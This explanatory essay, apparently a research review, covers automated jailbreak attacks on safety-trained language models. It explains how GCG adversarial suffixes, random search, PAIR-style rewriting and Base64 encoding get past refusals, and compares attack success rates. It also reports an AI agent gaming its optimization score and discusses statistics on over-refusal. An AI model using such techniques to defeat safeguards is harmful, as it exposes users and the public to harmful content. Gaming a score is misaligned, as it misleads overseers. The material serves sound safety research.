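# What automated adversarial attacks reveal about how safety training generalizes in language models

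## Safety training, adversarial inputs and misgeneralization

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can therefore produce content their developers do not want, such as instructions for crime. Developers respond with safety training, which is fine-tuning or preference training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest. It works well on ordinarily phrased requests but less well on adversarial inputs, which someone has chosen to make the model fail. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an algorithm that finds such inputs automatically. It produces an adversarial suffix, a short and usually nonsensical string that the attacker adds after a request to change the model's response.

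Researchers study these suffixes both as a threat and as a way to find out what safety training has taught a model. They ask how brittle that training is, meaning how easily an algorithm can find a way past a model's refusals. They also ask whether different models share the weakness, so that a suffix found on one works on another, and whether training a model against known attacks protects it against new ones or against ordinary changes in wording.

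### How a model learns to refuse

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps. For a request x and a response made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on:

p(response | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

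If "Sure" has probability 0.9 as the first token after a request for a soup recipe, and "here" has probability 0.8 after "Sure", then the model opens with "Sure here" 72% of the time. Refusals are generated the same way. A model refuses because the opening tokens of a refusal had high probability, and an input that moves enough probability to a different opening will prevent the refusal.

Pretraining on internet text produces a model that continues documents. Two further kinds of training turn it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example requests with good responses and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make each token of those responses more probable. For safety, the examples include harmful requests paired with refusals. Preference training works on whole responses. In the method that *Training language models to follow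 instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes for OpenAI's InstructGPT, people compare the model's responses, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict which response people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then shifts the first model towards responses with high predicted reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that preference training also gives the model examples of what to avoid, which plain supervised fine-tuning does not.

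Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning may generalize differently. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to navigate city streets using compass directions and were then tested with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised per-step accuracy on the new format from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. Because the task was navigation, the result is only weak evidence about how refusal generalizes.

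More recent safety training does not treat refusing and complying as the only options. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that OpenAI built into GPT-5. After a supervised stage, reinforcement learning scores each response between 0 and 1 for safety, s, and helpfulness, h, and the reward is h × s. A clearly unsafe answer gets zero reward however useful it is, but a refusal that offers safe alternatives can still score well. Yuan and colleagues justify the change by saying that the older approach depended too much on wording. Without any search algorithm being used, OpenAI's o3, trained the older way, answered a technical question about igniting fireworks when it read like an engineering exercise, but refused a slightly blunter version that asked for the same information.

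### What misgeneralization can mean

Misgeneralization occurs when behaviour learned in training extends to new inputs in a way the designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains how this can happen. Two settings of a model's weights can both do well on the training data yet behave differently on other inputs. Which one training produces depends on the tendencies of the learning method and on chance. In safety training, a model that refuses requests that would cause harm may be indistinguishable from one that refuses requests resembling the training examples it learned to refuse, until somebody tries an unusual input.

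The term can refer to quite different failures here, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

*Missing refusals.* The model's capabilities carry over to a new kind of input but its refusal behaviour does not, so it competently answers a request it should have refused. Suffix attacks are directly relevant to this failure, because a successful one leaves the original request intact and gets the model to answer it.

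Models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse some harmless ones, often because they resemble harmful ones. This is called over-refusal. In 2023, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 rejected several well-known role-play attacks every time, but it also refused a harmless control question placed in the same role-play text. Lambert reports that over-refusal has become less prominent as developers have narrowed what they train models to refuse.

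A model has learned a wrong goal when it pursues something other than what its designers intended. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

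A successful suffix does not prove that a model has learned the wrong goal, such as being informative and refusing only for show. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system only when it does nearly as well as possible at some non-trivial task in the new situation, whereas a suffix shows that one unusual input produced one kind of output. That output fits a goal of being informative, but it also fits a refusal habit tied to surface features of the request, or a quirk in the weights that nobody would describe as a goal. Shah and colleagues had the same difficulty with a much simpler case. InstructGPT gave advice on shoplifting when asked directly, and they speculated that it had learned to "provide an informative answer" regardless of harm. But they noted that the people rating its training responses had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness, in which case the model may have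 learned exactly what the ratings rewarded.

Langosco and colleagues say that capability failures and goal failures are hard to tell apart in supervised learning, and give adversarial examples as an illustration. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) goes further and says that even the published examples of goal misgeneralization cannot be shown conclusively to involve a wrongly learned goal.

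### Two explanations for missing refusals

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the most influential account of why safety-trained models fail to refuse. A jailbreak is any input, written by a person or found by an algorithm, that gets such a model to do what its training taught it to avoid. The paper traces jailbreaks to two failure modes. A hypothetical reading assistant, trained never to give away the ending of a detective novel, can illustrate both.

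Competing objectives arise when a model's training to predict text and follow instructions conflicts with its safety training. Suppose an assistant has been trained not to reveal the endings of mystery novels. A reader asks for an ending and adds that the reply must open with an enthusiastic promise to reveal it. The assistant makes the promise because the instruction looks harmless and it has learned to follow harmless instructions. A refusal is then unlikely, since text that opens with such a promise rarely goes on to decline, so the assistant names the murderer.

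Mismatched generalization occurs when a model's capabilities extend to inputs that its safety training didn't cover. Suppose the reader sends the same question in Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The assistant learned to read Base64 during pretraining, but the examples that taught it to keep endings secret were all in ordinary prose, so it answers the question.

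Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on 32 harmful requests, changing one element of the attack at a time. Asking GPT-4 to begin with a suitable phrase produced harmful answers to about 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when the phrase was just "Hello!". Telling it to avoid the usual language of refusal worked on 25%, while reversing those rules worked on none. The sample is small, and the opening phrase had no effect on Claude v1.3, but the comparisons suggest that the content of the instructions mattered, not just their presence. Base64 worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 but only 3% on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly because that model could not interpret the input.

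That last contrast is the basis for their claim that scale alone will not solve the problem. A larger model has more capabilities for safety training to cover, so mismatched generalization may get worse. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards, and adding parameters does not change that. InstructGPT-style preference training also penalizes drifting too far from the original model, so some trade-off between safety and ordinary text prediction is built in.

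The account is still more a hypothesis than an established mechanism. Wei and colleagues had no access to the weights or training data of the models they tested, and describe their confirmation as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two failure modes a prominent hypothesis and says it remains poorly understood why safeguards fail under particular attacks. Adversarial suffixes seem to involve both failure modes. GCG searches for a string that makes an agreeable opening probable, which looks like competing objectives. The string it finds also resembles nothing in the safety training data, which looks like mismatched generalization.

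### Average case, natural shift and worst case

"How often does the model refuse harmful requests?" has at least three answers, depending on where the requests come from.

Average-case behaviour is behaviour on the requests people actually send. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measure it at OpenAI by taking real conversations with an older model and having a new model write the next reply. Across three releases in the GPT-5 series, the predicted rates of misbehaviour correlated strongly with the rates after release (0.91 on a logarithmic scale).

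A natural distribution shift is a change in a model's inputs that occurs without anyone optimizing against the model. For example, users might switch languages or phrase a question in the past tense. Williams and colleagues also include new applications, new tools, world events and the seasons. When they replaced recent traffic with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, the typical error of their forecasts rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

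Worst-case behaviour is what happens on the most damaging input that an attacker could find. The first two kinds of measurement say little about it, and some arithmetic shows why. Take two imaginary models, each of which refuses 99.9% of ordinary harmful requests:

- Model A has a 0.1% chance of giving a harmful answer to any request.
- Model B refuses 999 requests in every thousand without fail, and answers the remaining one every time.

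Two models, A and B, can each give an average of one harmful answer when tested once on each of 1,000 randomly chosen requests, yet differ in how likely their worst request is to produce one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines an input's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour, which can be estimated by sampling many responses to the same input. The highest elicitation probability is 0.001 for model A and 1 for model B. Even when each probability is small, the chance of at least one harmful answer grows with the number of inputs. Over n inputs it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of input i. For model A, this is 63% after 1,000 requests.

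Suppose that model A also answers any request followed by one particular string of twenty tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of that length. Users do not pick tokens at random, but the figure gives an idea of how unlikely anyone is to type this string by accident. Model A therefore still refuses 99.9% of ordinary harmful requests, even though adding the string to any of them would make it comply.

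More testing of the same kind does not close the gap. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million; the chance is roughly one in ten. Jones and colleagues extrapolated beyond their test set, using 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But their method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones and that attackers do not adapt, and a search algorithm violates both assumptions.

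Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in real models without any automated suffix search. When they sent 32 harmful requests unaltered, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to one and Claude v1.3 to none. They then tried 28 attacks, and at least one worked for every request on both models. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are out of date, but the gap is a good reason not to infer how a model will respond to attacks from how it responds to unaltered requests.

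### Attack success rate

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. The judge may be a rule, a model or a person, and two judges can score the same answer differently.

The attack success rate (ASR) can mislead on its own, because some models answer harmful requests without any attack. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) therefore reports the change in ASR, written ΔASR, which is the rate with the suffix minus the rate without it, with negative values counted as zero. In the paper's tests on AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, the open model Koala-7B gave harmful answers 32% of the time with no suffix, while Llama2-7B-Chat never did. If a suffix then produced an ASR of 40% on both models,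 ΔASR would be 8 percentage points for Koala and 40 for Llama 2.

Even two carefully computed rates may not be comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats an ASR as an estimate of an underlying quantity, and holds that two ASRs can be compared only if those quantities are conceptually compatible and each ASR is a valid measure of its own. Wei and colleagues report two rates for GPT-4 that are easy to compare wrongly. Their best single attack succeeded on 94% of requests, while their 100% figure describes an attacker who can keep trying, since it counts a request as a success if any of the 28 attacks worked on it.

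## How automated search finds adversarial inputs

There are far too many possible suffixes for an algorithm to try them all, so it needs a way to find promising changes with little computation. An attacker with access to the model's weights, called white-box access, can compute a gradient, which measures how steeply a chosen quantity would rise or fall with a slight change to each number in the input.

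### Why text is harder to attack than images

A model receives an image as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. An attacker can use the gradient to shift every number slightly in the direction that makes the desired output more likely, then recompute the gradient and repeat. Each step still produces an image.

Text cannot be changed in arbitrarily small steps. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has only 50,000 embeddings. A small step away from the embedding of "cat" lands on a point that belongs to no token, so nobody can type it, and rounding to the nearest token usually gives "cat" again. A larger step may reach another token, but the slope at "cat" predicts poorly what happens that far away.

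*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) reports that attacks meant to make chatbots produce toxic phrases worked much more often when they altered images than when they altered text. The image attacks succeeded every time on every image-reading model tested. With text alone, the better of two existing search methods succeeded in at most 8% of tests on Vicuna, an open chatbot. One of the image-reading models, Mini GPT-4, passes its images to an unmodified copy of Vicuna, so the weakness seems to have been in the language model itself, and the text searches were not good enough to find it.

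### From HotFlip to GCG

Researchers solved part of the problem by writing each token as a one-hot vector, a list with an entry for every token in the vocabulary. The current token's entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Multiplying this list by the table of embeddings gives the token's embedding. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains that multiplication has a gradient, whereas looking up a row in a table does not. The gradient has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, and the difference between two entries estimates how much replacing one token with the other would help or hurt the attack.

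*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to attack a classifier that reads news stories one character at a time and sorts them by topic. Testing every possible change exactly would have required running the classifier once for each, but a single backward pass, the calculation that produces the gradient, estimated the effects of all of them. In one story, changing the last letter of "mood" moved the classifier from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% confidence in "Sci/Tech".

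*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) averaged the gradient over batches of examples to find short triggers that worked on many inputs. One target model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied or contradicted the second. Adding one negative word made it label 99.43% of the implications as contradictions. The trigger words matched known biases in the training data, so the search had also revealed a shortcut the model had learned.

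The next step came from *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which searched for prompts to find out what language models know without fine-tuning, rather than to attack them. BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative with 63.2% accuracy using a handwritten prompt and 82.3% using one found by search. AutoPrompt updates one token at a time. It uses the gradient to pick a few promising replacements, runs the model on each and keeps the best. GCG follows nearly the same procedure, except that each step compares replacements from every position in the suffix.

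### How GCG works

GCG needs a quantity to minimize, which it calculates from a target opening. Zou and colleagues use one in which the model agrees to the request and repeats what it asked for. The loss is the negative log-probability of that opening:

L(suffix) = −log p(opening | request, suffix)

If a model opens with "Sure here" 72% of the time, the loss for that opening is −ln 0.72, or about 0.33. At 1%, the loss is about 4.6. A loss of zero would mean the model is certain to begin this way.

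The target covers only the opening of the response, partly because the opening words strongly influence what follows. This also saves computation. Carlini and colleagues point out that scoring a fixed opening takes one forward pass (a single run of the model), whereas judging a full response means generating it token by token. The target repeats the request because a suffix could otherwise make "Sure" likely by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke.

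Each step of the algorithm then has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every suffix position. This gives a linear estimate of the effect of every single-token swap.
2. Shortlist the tokens with the best estimates at each position, and draw a random sample of swaps from the shortlists.
3. Run the model on each sampled suffix to find its exact loss.
4. Make the swap with the lowest exact loss, and start again.

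The method is "greedy" because it picks the best available swap without accounting for later swaps. The "coordinate" is the position it changes.

The search uses the gradient only to propose candidates, then chooses between them by their exact loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with a prediction of it that takes less compute. The prediction can be inexact because the final choice still depends on the exact loss.

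### One step by hand

Suppose that a vocabulary has four tokens (lamp, fork, moon and tin) and that each embedding is a single number, x. A user asks a model to name a dish. The suffix is currently the one token "lamp", and the target opening is "Soup". Suppose also that the loss is

L(x) = 2 − 0.6x + 0.25x²

"Lamp" is at x = 0, where the loss is 2 and the probability of "Soup" is e⁻², or 13.5%. The slope there is −0.6, so the linear estimate of the change in loss from moving to x is −0.6x.

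| Token | x | Estimated loss | Exact loss | Probability of "Soup" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp (current) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 13.5% |
| fork | 1 | 1.40 | 1.65 | 19.2% |
| moon | 3 | 0.20 | 2.45 | 8.6% |
| tin | −1 | 2.60 | 2.85 | 5.8% |

The estimate ranks "moon" first by a wide margin. If GCG shortlists "moon" and "fork" and runs the model on both, "moon" raises the loss and "fork" lowers it, so GCG picks "fork". An algorithm that relied on the gradient alone would have picked "moon" and made "Soup" less likely. The slope at "lamp" gives the right direction, but the curve turns upwards at x = 1.2, and "moon" lies well beyond that point.

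Exact evaluation can correct errors only among the sampled swaps. If the sample had contained "moon" but not "fork", GCG would have chosen "moon", because the original algorithm takes the best sampled swap even when it makes the suffix worse.

Real estimates go wrong for the same reason. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the error in the linear estimate depends on the distance between the two tokens' embeddings. *TAO-Attack* (2026) adds that a distant token can score well even when it lies away from the best direction, because the score increases with the size of the step as well as with how closely it follows that direction.

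These errors are common. Li and colleagues compared the estimated and true rankings of shortlisted tokens, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. GCG scored 0.044. Correcting for distance raised this to 0.285, which supports their explanation. The test covered only tokens that the gradient had already shortlisted, so the shortlist itself may still be better than a random draw. The low score helps explain why GCG has to evaluate so many swaps, about 256,000 for each request in the original set-up.

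### One suffix for several requests and models

To find a universal suffix, GCG adds up the losses for several requests and searches for swaps that reduce the total. Suppose one suffix has losses of 0.2 and 3.0 on two requests, while another has losses of 1.0 and 1.2. GCG selects the second suffix because its total is 2.2 rather than 3.2, even though the first suffix is much better on the first request.

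The same sum can include several models. Zou and colleagues used this to produce suffixes to try on models whose weights they could not access. The gradients can be added directly only if the models split text into the same tokens, because each gradient entry must refer to the same token in every model.

### How GCG compared with earlier optimizers

Zou and colleagues compared optimizers by how often they found a prompt that made a model produce an exact harmful string. They tested 100 strings from a collection whose strings averaged 16 tokens. GCG succeeded on 88% of them with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, while AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% and 3%. Two other methods, which search among continuous values before choosing tokens, produced none of the strings on either model.

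GCG and AutoPrompt ran the same number of evaluations at each step, so GCG's advantage came from considering substitutions at every position. The size of that advantage depended heavily on the task, and an easy target can hide a large difference between optimizers. When any reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful request counted as a success, AutoPrompt reached 95% on Vicuna and GCG reached 99%. On Llama 2, the figures were 45% and 56%.

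### Searching without gradients

Companies offer many models only through an interface that returns text, sometimes with some token probabilities. Attackers with this black-box access can't compute the model's gradients, so they need other search methods, which tend to find other kinds of weakness.

*Random search* needs the probabilities that a model assigns to its output tokens. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) randomly change a few neighbouring tokens in a suffix and keep the change if it makes an agreeable first word, such as "Sure", more probable. Like GCG, random search finds strings with little or no readable meaning that shift how the response begins.

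Their full method also used instructions written by hand. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, with GPT-4 as judge, the instructions alone worked on none of 50 harmful requests. Adding random search raised the ASR to 50%, and starting the search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request raised it to 100%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, but the comparison shows how much a search's success can depend on its starting point.

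*Language models that rewrite prompts* need only the target's responses and a judge to score them. Andriushchenko and colleagues credit PAIR, a 2023 method by Chao and colleagues, as the first of this kind. The later TAP method explores a branching tree of rewrites. In the earlier example of an assistant trained to keep the endings of detective novels secret, the attacking model might ask for an ending directly, read the refusal, and then ask again as a librarian writing a catalogue entry. If that also fails, it might pose as a screenwriter adapting the book. A successful rewrite is readable, so it can reveal which roles, reasons or settings the safety training fails to cover. However, this kind of search is unlikely to find a meaningless suffix.

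*Reinforcement learning* can train an attacking model in advance, so it does not start from scratch on each request. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this way in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. The attacker wrote an attack, the target responded, and a judge model checked the response against a list of criteria. The attacker received a high reward if the attack worked, a low one if it did not, and the lowest if its output contained no usable attack.

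An attacker trained this way learns whatever its judge rewards. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that feedback from an ordinary content-safety classifier might produce a model that can only elicit profanity. They therefore held some goals out of training and tested the attacker on them with detection programs that weren't used in training. The attacker improved on those goals too, so it had learned more than how to score well with one judge.

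*Repeated sampling* is the simplest method. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attacker can send the same request many times and keep any harmful answer. A variant makes small random changes to the wording each time. Both methods require only the model's responses and a judge. Because small chances add up over many attempts, sampling can find a response that is rare but possible on ordinary inputs, but it is very unlikely to find an adversarial suffix.

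### Optimizers designed by AI agents

In 2026, researchers began to automate the design of the search algorithms themselves. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents code and results for 33 published methods, and a program that scored new methods under a fixed computing budget. An agent proposed a search algorithm, wrote the code, tested it and used the result to plan its next attempt. The main agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

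In one task, an optimizer had to find a 15-token suffix that made a model produce ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The model received no other input. A random target has no meaning to exploit and gives the model no reason to refuse, so the task measures how good the optimizer is at optimizing. Claude ran 100 experiments on three models, and the researchers then tested the results on new targets and two further models. Some of the average losses on new targets were:

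| Optimizer | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, default settings | 7.62 | 4.15 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned automatically | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.26 |
| Best published method, tuned automatically | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.51 |
| Claude's design with the lowest training loss | 0.27 | 4.49 | 1.85 |

Claude's design had the lowest average, but on Llama-2-7B it did slightly worse than GCG with default settings. Tuning alone made GCG considerably stronger, so comparing a new method with an untuned one can make the new method seem more original than it is.

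The agents depended heavily on earlier work. Claude's best training loss on Qwen was 0.12 when it started with the full library and 2.12 when it started with GCG alone. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the corresponding losses were 1.06 and 6.03. Agents in the restricted runs could still use the internet, where Claude found another published method.

Most of the progress came from combining parts of existing methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mostly ways to escape local optima, which are suffixes that no single token swap improves even though better suffixes exist. Claude wrote optimizers that replaced some tokens at random when a search stopped improving. *Claudini* attributes the lack of more original ideas partly to the set-up, in which agents could learn only from complete runs. Recombination was still enough to beat the published methods, and the resulting optimizers also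 worked against a model trained to resist attacks.

In a separate run, Claude began to game the score once it ran out of real improvements, trying many random seeds and starting new searches from its previous best suffix. These changes sharply lowered the training loss but did not help on new targets.

A method that works well on harmful requests can still do poorly on random targets. Random search averaged a loss of 12.3 on random targets, far worse than GCG, after the researchers removed the hand-written instructions that had helped it succeed on harmful requests. Faster-GCG averaged 10.8, also much worse than GCG, although Li and colleagues report that it needs only an eighth as many evaluations as GCG on harmful requests. They have revised their method since the 2024 version that *Claudini* cites, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

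### What a failed search can show

A successful search proves that a harmful input exists, but a failed one may mean either that none exists or only that the algorithm missed it. Carlini and colleagues separated these possibilities by building tests with known solutions. For example, the small model GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but placing an unusual piece of text before "Barack" can make it produce a closing bracket instead. They used brute force to find many such cases, each with a target output that had a probability of about one in a million. Then they tested whether the leading text-search methods could find an input that produced the same output.

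ARCA solved 11.1% of the tests, and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. Both methods had also mostly failed against Vicuna, but their poor results on these tests show that those failures revealed very little about Vicuna. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a stronger text attack might succeed, and about a month later a team that included two of these researchers published GCG.

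The random-token task in *Claudini* also has a known solution. The suffix is longer than the target, so it has room for both the target and an instruction to repeat it. On Qwen, the best published optimizer, with default settings, had an average loss of about 4. GPT-5.5 found the shortcut within eight attempts and started its search with the target already in the suffix, which reduced the loss on new targets to 0.04. The researchers excluded this entry because they wanted better optimizers rather than better starting points, but an attacker would have no reason to exclude it.

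Starting points also matter when these algorithms are used for harmless purposes. Cardoso and colleagues searched for text that strongly activates particular features in Gemma 2 2B, a small model. Parallel searches for the same feature often ended with very different losses, so a single failed run would have been misleading.

A failed attack is better evidence that a model is robust when the optimizer has solved similar problems with known answers, and when the attackers have tried many starting points and adapted their method to the model. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack should at least pass their tests before anyone relies on it to measure robustness. *Claudini* argues for a stricter standard, under which a new defence should have to survive optimizers that AI agents have designed specifically to break it.

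## How brittle safety training is under optimized attack

Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, is the standard test case for attacks on safety training. Meade and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter chat version on more than 400 unaltered requests, and it gave no harmful answers. Yet Zou and colleagues used GCG to find a single suffix that made the same model comply with 84% of 100 harmful requests not used in the search.

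### Conflicting results on Llama 2

Zou and colleagues optimized that suffix on 25 requests, and it worked on 88% of them. When GCG searched for a separate suffix for each request, it succeeded only 56% of the time. A suffix for one request should be at least as easy to find as one that has to work on many, so some of the separate searches probably failed because of the algorithm and not because the model was robust.

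Meade and colleagues used the same algorithm and came to nearly the opposite conclusion, describing models that had preference training for safety (Llama 2, Gemma and Starling) as extremely hard to attack. When they optimized three suffixes directly on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, its rate of harmful answers rose by an average of 4 percentage points. One suffix worked on 3 of 25 requests, and the other two had no effect.

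Models that had learned to refuse only through supervised fine-tuning were much easier to attack. Meade and colleagues made one by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 2 on responses from the 7-billion-parameter chat model. The resulting model refused almost as reliably as the chat model, giving harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of unaltered requests across five test sets. But GCG still reached a high success rate on it within the first few steps, so it had not gained the chat model's resistance to attack.

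Andriushchenko and colleagues then reported a 100% attack success rate on all three sizes of Llama 2, including the one on which GCG had raised the rate by 4 points. Their adaptive random search also reached 100% on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT-4o and a model trained to resist GCG.

### Why the figures differ

| | Zou and colleagues | Meade and colleagues | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
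| Requests scored | 100 held-out | 25, from a more varied set | 50, chosen for variety |
| Suffix | One for all requests | One for all requests | One for each request |
| Handwritten instructions | None | None | Adapted to each model |
| Search limit | 500 steps | 24 hours | 10,000 steps, with up to ten restarts |
| Judge | List of refusal phrases | Llama Guard | GPT-4, top score required |
| Reported figure | One suffix | Average gain from three suffixes | Success on any attempt |

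Checking for refusal phrases is a crude way to judge whether an attack succeeded, because any response without a listed phrase counts as a success, whether or not it is harmful. In one of Meade and colleagues' examples, a suffix led Starling to answer a request about shoplifting with a guide to avoiding theft, which advised shoppers to make a list and stick to it. The method can also count a harmful answer as a refusal if the answer contains a listed word such as "illegal".

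Llama Guard, a model that labels responses as harmful or harmless, avoids both errors but does not check whether an answer is relevant or useful. Andriushchenko and colleagues read the responses themselves and found that about 20% of GPT-4's positive verdicts on Claude 2.1 were wrong, compared with fewer than 5% on other models.

The choice of judge cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the highest figures came from a demanding judge. The requests probably mattered too. All three teams drew on AdvBench, a repetitive collection in which 25 of the original instructions contain the word "bomb". A suffix that works on a few of those is likely to work on the rest, so held-out requests are a weaker test than they seem.

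The teams differed most in how hard they searched and how closely they fitted the attack to the model. On GPT-4o, Andriushchenko and colleagues' standard instructions worked for none of the 50 requests. A version rewritten for that model worked for 72%, and adding random search and better starting points raised this to 100%.

Successful inputs for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 therefore existed for all 50 requests in the set, but GCG mostly failed to find a shared suffix in the time Meade and colleagues allowed. They explicitly do not claim that no such suffixes exist. Their result still shows that, under the same search, the preference-trained models took longer to break than the imitators and often did not break at all.

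### One set of runs, several success rates

Meade and colleagues also repeated Zou and colleagues' experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with the same phrase-list judge and the same number of steps. The best of their three suffixes worked on 59.7% of held-out requests, but the average was 38.0%, so the other two averaged about 27%. The average is a better guide to what a single run will produce, though the best result matters more for an attacker who can test several suffixes and keep the most successful one.

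Counting a request as broken if any suffix works on it gives a higher figure still. Imagine three searches for a suffix that makes a chatbot reveal the endings of ten detective novels:

| Suffix | Novels whose endings the chatbot reveals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| B | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 40% |
| C | 8, 9 | 20% |

The three suffixes succeed 40% of the time on average, and the best succeeds 60% of the time, but an attacker who tries all three gets nine endings out of ten. A researcher could truthfully report the success rate as 40%, 60% or 90%.

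Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that the success rate of an earlier method, which used a language model to rephrase requests persuasively, depended heavily on the number of attempts. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it succeeded on 92% of requests with ten attempts per request and 46% with one. If every request had a 46% chance of success on each independent attempt, ten attempts would have succeeded on 99.8% of requests (1 − 0.54¹⁰). The actual rate was lower, which suggests that some requests were much harder than average.

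### Counting the cost of an attack

Even a carefully reported ASR counts every attempt equally, however much computation it takes. It also doesn't reflect how many attempts an attack needed. If one chatbot reveals an ending on the first attempt and another on the tenth, both have an ASR of 100% after ten attempts. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) borrows an idea from computer security, where engineers rate a system by the work needed to break it. The paper adds up the arithmetic operations that an attack uses and plots the share of requests broken against the average number of operations per request. One summary of this curve is the average number of operations at which the attack has broken half the requests.

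A forward pass over L tokens through a model with N parameters takes about 2NL operations, which is 1.6 trillion for 100 tokens and 8 billion parameters. GCG needs more than a hundred passes at each step because it tests so many candidate suffixes. PAIR needs far fewer, though the attacker must also run the model that rewrites the request. Ready-made templates, such as role-play text wrapped around a request, take even less compute.

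Ehghaghi and colleagues applied this accounting to Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The success rates below are for ten steps or attempts per request, and the costs are in trillions of operations:

| Stage of Tulu 3 | GCG: cost to break half | GCG: ASR | PAIR: ASR | Templates: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 59 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
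| After supervised fine-tuning | Not reached | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After preference training | 521 | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 504 | 54% | 79% | 90% |

Supervised fine-tuning gave Tulu 3 most of its resistance, and the later stages reduced it. Meade and colleagues found preference-trained models harder to attack, which seems to contradict this result. But they compared models from different developers, and their preference-trained group included only models whose preference training targeted safety. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that Tulu 3's preference data included few adversarial examples and that rewarding correct answers may have weakened careful refusal, though they tested neither explanation. If they are right, the content of preference training matters more than whether a model has had it.

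Across three sizes of Qwen2.5, the compute GCG needed to succeed on half the requests rose twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. Most of that increase comes from running a larger model, since the largest has about 15 times as many parameters and each GCG step on it takes roughly 15 times as much compute. Resistance did improve somewhat, as GCG's success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%. Templates still worked on 94% of requests to the largest model.

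Extra safety training can also protect against one kind of attack while making another easier. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with additional reinforcement learning for safety on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. This training cut PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Protection also varied by subject. Template attacks took roughly five times as much effort to succeed on half the harassment requests as on half the cybercrime requests.

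Ehghaghi and colleagues ran their search for ten steps, compared with 500 for Zou and colleagues, and did not adapt their attacks to each model. Their results therefore measure how well the models resist weak attacks, and don't establish how they would perform in the worst case.

### Is refusal unusually easy to override?

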